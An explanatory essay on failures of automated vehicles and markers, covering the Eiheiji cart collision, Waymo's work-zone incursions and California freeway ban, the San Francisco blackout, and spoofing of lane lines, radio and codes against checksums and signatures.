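An investigation of a single accident can sometimes show which assumption about a road failed, while a crash rate can't because it combines every kind of mistake into one number.

### A parked bicycle in Eiheiji

The Japanese town of Eiheiji runs driverless electric carts along about 2 kilometres of a former railway line. Japan's transport ministry approved them in March 2023, the country's first approval of Level 4 automation, which needs no driver on board or at a remote desk as long as stated conditions hold. One person still monitors up to three carts from a distance, according to Eiheiji Town's *自動運転「ZEN drive」の取組について* (2023).

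The carts follow an electromagnetic cable in the path at up to 12 kilometres per hour, much as the Westrack trucks followed theirs. METI, the economy ministry, also lists radio tags along the route. On 29 October 2023 a cart with four passengers, moving at about 4 kilometres per hour, hit the pedal of a parked bicycle. The cart detected the impact and made an emergency stop, and nobody was hurt. According to The Japan Times (2023), the town's investigation found that the sensor unit had recognised the bicycle but the camera had not.

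A cart at that speed can stop in about 60 centimetres, even with gentle braking. The newspaper does not explain why the cart didn't stop after the sensor unit's detection. The program may have required the camera and the sensor unit to agree, or it may have calculated that the pedal was just outside the cart's path. Requiring agreement reduces needless stops but causes more missed obstacles. If each device misses 1% of obstacles independently, a program that stops only when both detect an obstacle misses about 2%, while one that stops when either does misses 0.01%.

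The reported cause did not involve the cable, which marks the cart's path but cannot detect what is standing on it. In an earlier approval of the same route, the transport ministry had listed several assumptions about the environment. The cart had to be on the cable with a detectable magnetic field, the surface could not be icy, and rain, snow or fog could not be heavy enough to hide pedestrians. The ministry did not require an empty path and could hardly have done so, since its outline of a 2020 trial describes the route as a cycle and pedestrian path with 12 road crossings. The cart had to detect bicycles with its own sensors.

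A painted strip showing how much room the cart needs might have helped the cyclist to park clear of it. More markers for the cart would not have helped, nor would radio, because a parked bicycle sends no messages. The town chose to improve the sensing, and Arab News reports that the service resumed in March 2024 after work on the carts' visual recognition. A cart that stopped for anything solid within its width would not have needed to recognise a bicycle, and a needless stop at walking pace does little harm.

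### Closed lanes in Phoenix and the Bay Area

Waymo's trouble with freeway work zones began months before California's order. According to the company's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, one car in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures.

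On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off the lane next to theirs and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 driving systems. New software was meant to recognise work zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, although *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* (Walford, 2026) cites a report that rides resumed in late July.

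On 5 November three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police vehicles running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. The department's spokesman called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The department also stressed that Waymo had already taken corrective action after May, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports.

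Waymo replied that the entries on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. Potter adds in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company called the episodes largely isolated and had offered freeway rides in five of its 15 metropolitan areas.

The 16 entries took place on only four days, which is hard to reconcile with calling them "isolated". They probably clustered because cars with the same software make the same mistake when they meet the same closure, whereas a human driver who misreads a row of cones doesn't affect the next driver's judgement. The shared software could also be an advantage, since a fleet can warn every other car as soon as one enters a closed lane, provided a person or system detects the first entry.

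### Would digital notices have kept the cars out?

American road agencies can publish closures in a common machine-readable format, the Work Zone Data Exchange. It gives the location, times and closed lanes of each work zone, and an agency can mark whether it has verified them.

Such a notice would probably have prevented the Phoenix entries, because the closures were planned and the cars only had to avoid certain ramps at certain hours. Waymo's remedy included operational changes to identify planned work.

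The May entries are less clear. Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the work zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A notice would have helped with the first problem. It would not have helped a car that had detected the closed lane but entered it anyway to avoid something its program ranked as worse. Better markers and sensors would not correct that mistake either, because it lies in how the car responds to what it detects.

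Cones make the problem harder because they often stand tens of metres apart, which leaves room for a car to pass between them. Stopping for anything solid would have protected the bicycle in Eiheiji, but it does not keep a car out of a coned-off lane. For that, the car's program has to apply the convention that a row of cones marks a lane as closed.

Neither the department's statement nor Waymo's reply gives a cause for what happened on 5 November. Waymo had by then changed its software and its handling of planned closures, which suggests that the information about this closure was missing or wrong, or that the cars did not act on it. Notices go out of date easily. If a crew plans to close a lane at 22:00 but sets out its cones at 21:40, every car that relies on the notice has the wrong information for 20 minutes.

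The underlying weakness is that a car treats a road without a notice as open. A road agency could reverse this by continually broadcasting which lanes are open, and automated cars would leave the freeway when the broadcast stopped. This would remove the danger of a failed transmitter, but not of a forgotten update. However, a radio fault would push every automated car onto local streets, and the agency would have to keep the status of every lane current at all hours.

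A traffic break moves with the police cars, so a planned notice does not help. California's new rules for automated vehicles, which took effect in April 2026, come closer to what is needed. They let emergency officials send companies an electronic boundary around an area that their fleets must leave or avoid within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A car at 65 miles per hour travels 3.5 kilometres in that time. The car on Interstate 280 needed either a direct message from the patrol cars or the ability to recognise what they were doing.

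### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and stayed there, adding to traffic jams, and the company suspended its service that evening.

In California, drivers must treat a dark traffic light as an all-way stop. Waymo said its cars were designed to do this and had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm it was safe to go, and the power cut produced so many requests at once that the answers came late.

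By this account, the cars generally perceived the dark traffic lights correctly. The failure came from assuming that only a few cars would need help from staff at the same time. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars normally send five. If a power cut raises that to 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait another 15 minutes.

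Radio transmitters at the junctions would have helped little without their own batteries, because they would have lost power along with the traffic lights. A car that treats a missing radio signal as a red light, the precaution that suits the proofs about intersections, would have stayed where it was. That is safe for one car at one junction, but a few dozen stopped cars can block a fire engine.

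A single announcement of the power cut from the electricity company or the city would have been more useful, because each car could then have applied the stop-sign rule without sending a request. Waymo said afterwards that it would give its cars this kind of information. Some cities put retroreflective borders around their traffic lights so that headlights make them visible even when the lamps are off. This mainly helps human drivers, since Waymo's maps already show where the lights are.

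The electronic boundaries in the 2026 rules would keep additional cars from entering the area. Sierra Daily News reports that any car already inside has to leave. But a car waiting for a remote answer can't leave until it gets one.

### Accidents without a denominator

None of these reports gives a failure rate, but a rough one can be estimated for Eiheiji. Arab News reports that 1,348 people had used the service by April 2024. If each trip carried one to four people, the carts had made about 340 to 1,350 trips with passengers. One accident in that many trips is consistent with a true rate anywhere between one in 60 and one in 53,000 trips.

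Totals are also hard to interpret. In a collection of cases for towns planning trials, Japan's transport ministry counts one accident or incident related to automated driving functions in 2022, two in 2023 and five in 2024. It attributes the increase to the growing number of trials and warns that the count includes only cases it knows of. The causes it lists also include problems other than perception, such as sudden acceleration that made a passenger fall, confusion between automatic and manual mode, and a wrongly set route.

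Publicity affects which cases people examine. The video from Interstate 280 circulated widely, and the department cited the incident in its order. Human drivers who stray into a closed lane do not have to file a report. The recall describes a real defect, but without a count of the closures Waymo's cars passed, the 16 entries can't show whether the cars handle closures worse than people do.

### Deliberate changes

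Accidental damage rarely produces a valid marker. A person who wants to mislead a machine can choose one.

Some shoplifters stick the barcode of a cheap product onto an expensive one. The code is genuine, so the scanner reads it correctly and the check digit is valid. The same kind of error happens by accident when a hospital patient is given someone else's wristband. A better scanner would not catch the swap, but an independent measurement can, which is one reason many self-service checkouts weigh the shopping.

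Lane lines are easier to imitate because they carry no code. In 2019 researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab used stickers on the road to make a Tesla's steering system follow a lane that was not there. They showed this with one system at one site, and their experiment is not evidence that anyone does it on public roads. Comparing the lines with the kerb, a map and the paths of other vehicles could help a car detect false ones.

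In 2018 a group led by University of Michigan researchers studied a traffic-light controller that allots green time according to the positions and speeds that cars report by radio. They found that false reports from a single car could cause long delays for everyone else.

In August 2023 someone transmitted false stop signals over the Polish railways' radio and halted about 20 trains, mostly near Szczecin. The older radio system could not check who had sent a signal. It was left open so that anyone on the railway who saw a danger could stop all the trains nearby, and a needless stop seemed to do little harm. For the same reason, the attack caused delays rather than injuries. But stopping a train is not always harmless, and a system that anyone can trigger may also teach staff to distrust real alarms.

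### Why a checksum does not stop a forger

Error-detecting codes protect against noise because noise changes digits independently of the rule that connects them. A forger can get past them by following the rule. On a grocery label, the forger chooses the first eleven digits and calculates the twelfth, so the forged number always passes the check.

A longer code does not prevent forgery. A random 36-bit pattern matches an AprilTag from the 36h10 family about once in 31 million tries, but anyone can print a tag from the published list. Likewise, anyone who knows the formula can compute the 85 check bits in a railway balise's message. In 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that the radio link between the front and rear of American freight trains had this weakness. The link used an error-detecting code but did not properly authenticate the sender, so a forged message could apply the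 brakes.

A digital signature is made with a secret that the reader does not need to check it. In a toy version, the public numbers are 3 and 33, and the signer's secret is 7. To sign the message 4, the signer calculates 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it by calculating 16³ = 4,096 and dividing by 33, which leaves the message, 4. If someone changes the message to 5, the signature no longer matches.

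Anyone can work out the 7 here because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Real systems of this type use numbers hundreds of digits long. V2I radio uses a different kind of arithmetic, but it also has a secret key and a public key.

Signatures therefore keep out forgers who lack the key, but, as with the outdated junction map, they don't show that a message is true. The car that sent false positions to the traffic light could have signed them all with its own valid key. To catch such messages, the controller needs other evidence, such as a detector in the road that finds no car at the reported position. Signatures also can't stop someone from jamming the radio, so the receiver still needs a safe way to respond when no messages arrive.

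Printed markers have less room for digital signatures than radio messages do. A common type of signature takes 512 bits, about 14 times the payload of a 36-bit AprilTag. A marker with that capacity would have to be nearly four times as wide if its cells stayed the same size. If the marker stayed the same width instead, a camera could read it from only about a quarter of the distance. That may be acceptable on a parcel, but it is a serious problem for a robot that looks for markers across a hall.

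### Copied and moved markers

A photocopy of a signed label has the same valid signature as the original. A radio message can include the current time to guard against copying, but a printed label can't. A genuine label that someone has moved to another aisle is even harder to detect, because the label itself hasn't changed.

The owner can include the marker's intended position in the signed data, or record it in a map, so that the vehicle can compare it with its own estimate. Warehouse robots can already use this comparison to reject a floor code from the far side of the building. The comparison detects only displacements larger than the error in the vehicle's estimate, and a vehicle whose estimate was accurate enough to detect every displacement would have little need for the markers. For example, a train whose estimate may be wrong by 55 metres could not detect that a balise was 30 metres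 out of place.

Designers can allow for this by adding the largest undetectable displacement to the safety distance, but the vehicle then loses much of the precision the marker was supposed to provide.

Small displacements can also add up. Each time a vehicle reads a marker, it resets its estimate to the marker's supposed position. If every marker in a row is a centimetre further off than the one before, each comparison passes, but after 50 markers the vehicle is half a metre from where it should be. This can happen without an attacker. Creeping asphalt did something similar to the cable at Westrack.

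Detecting such a drift requires a reference independent of the markers. Outdoors, satellite positions can provide one, within their own error, but they can also be forged. The regress objection applies here too, and now a person can exploit each unchecked assumption. For a closed site, the practical answer is to control who can reach the markers and have a surveyor periodically measure them against fixed points in the building.
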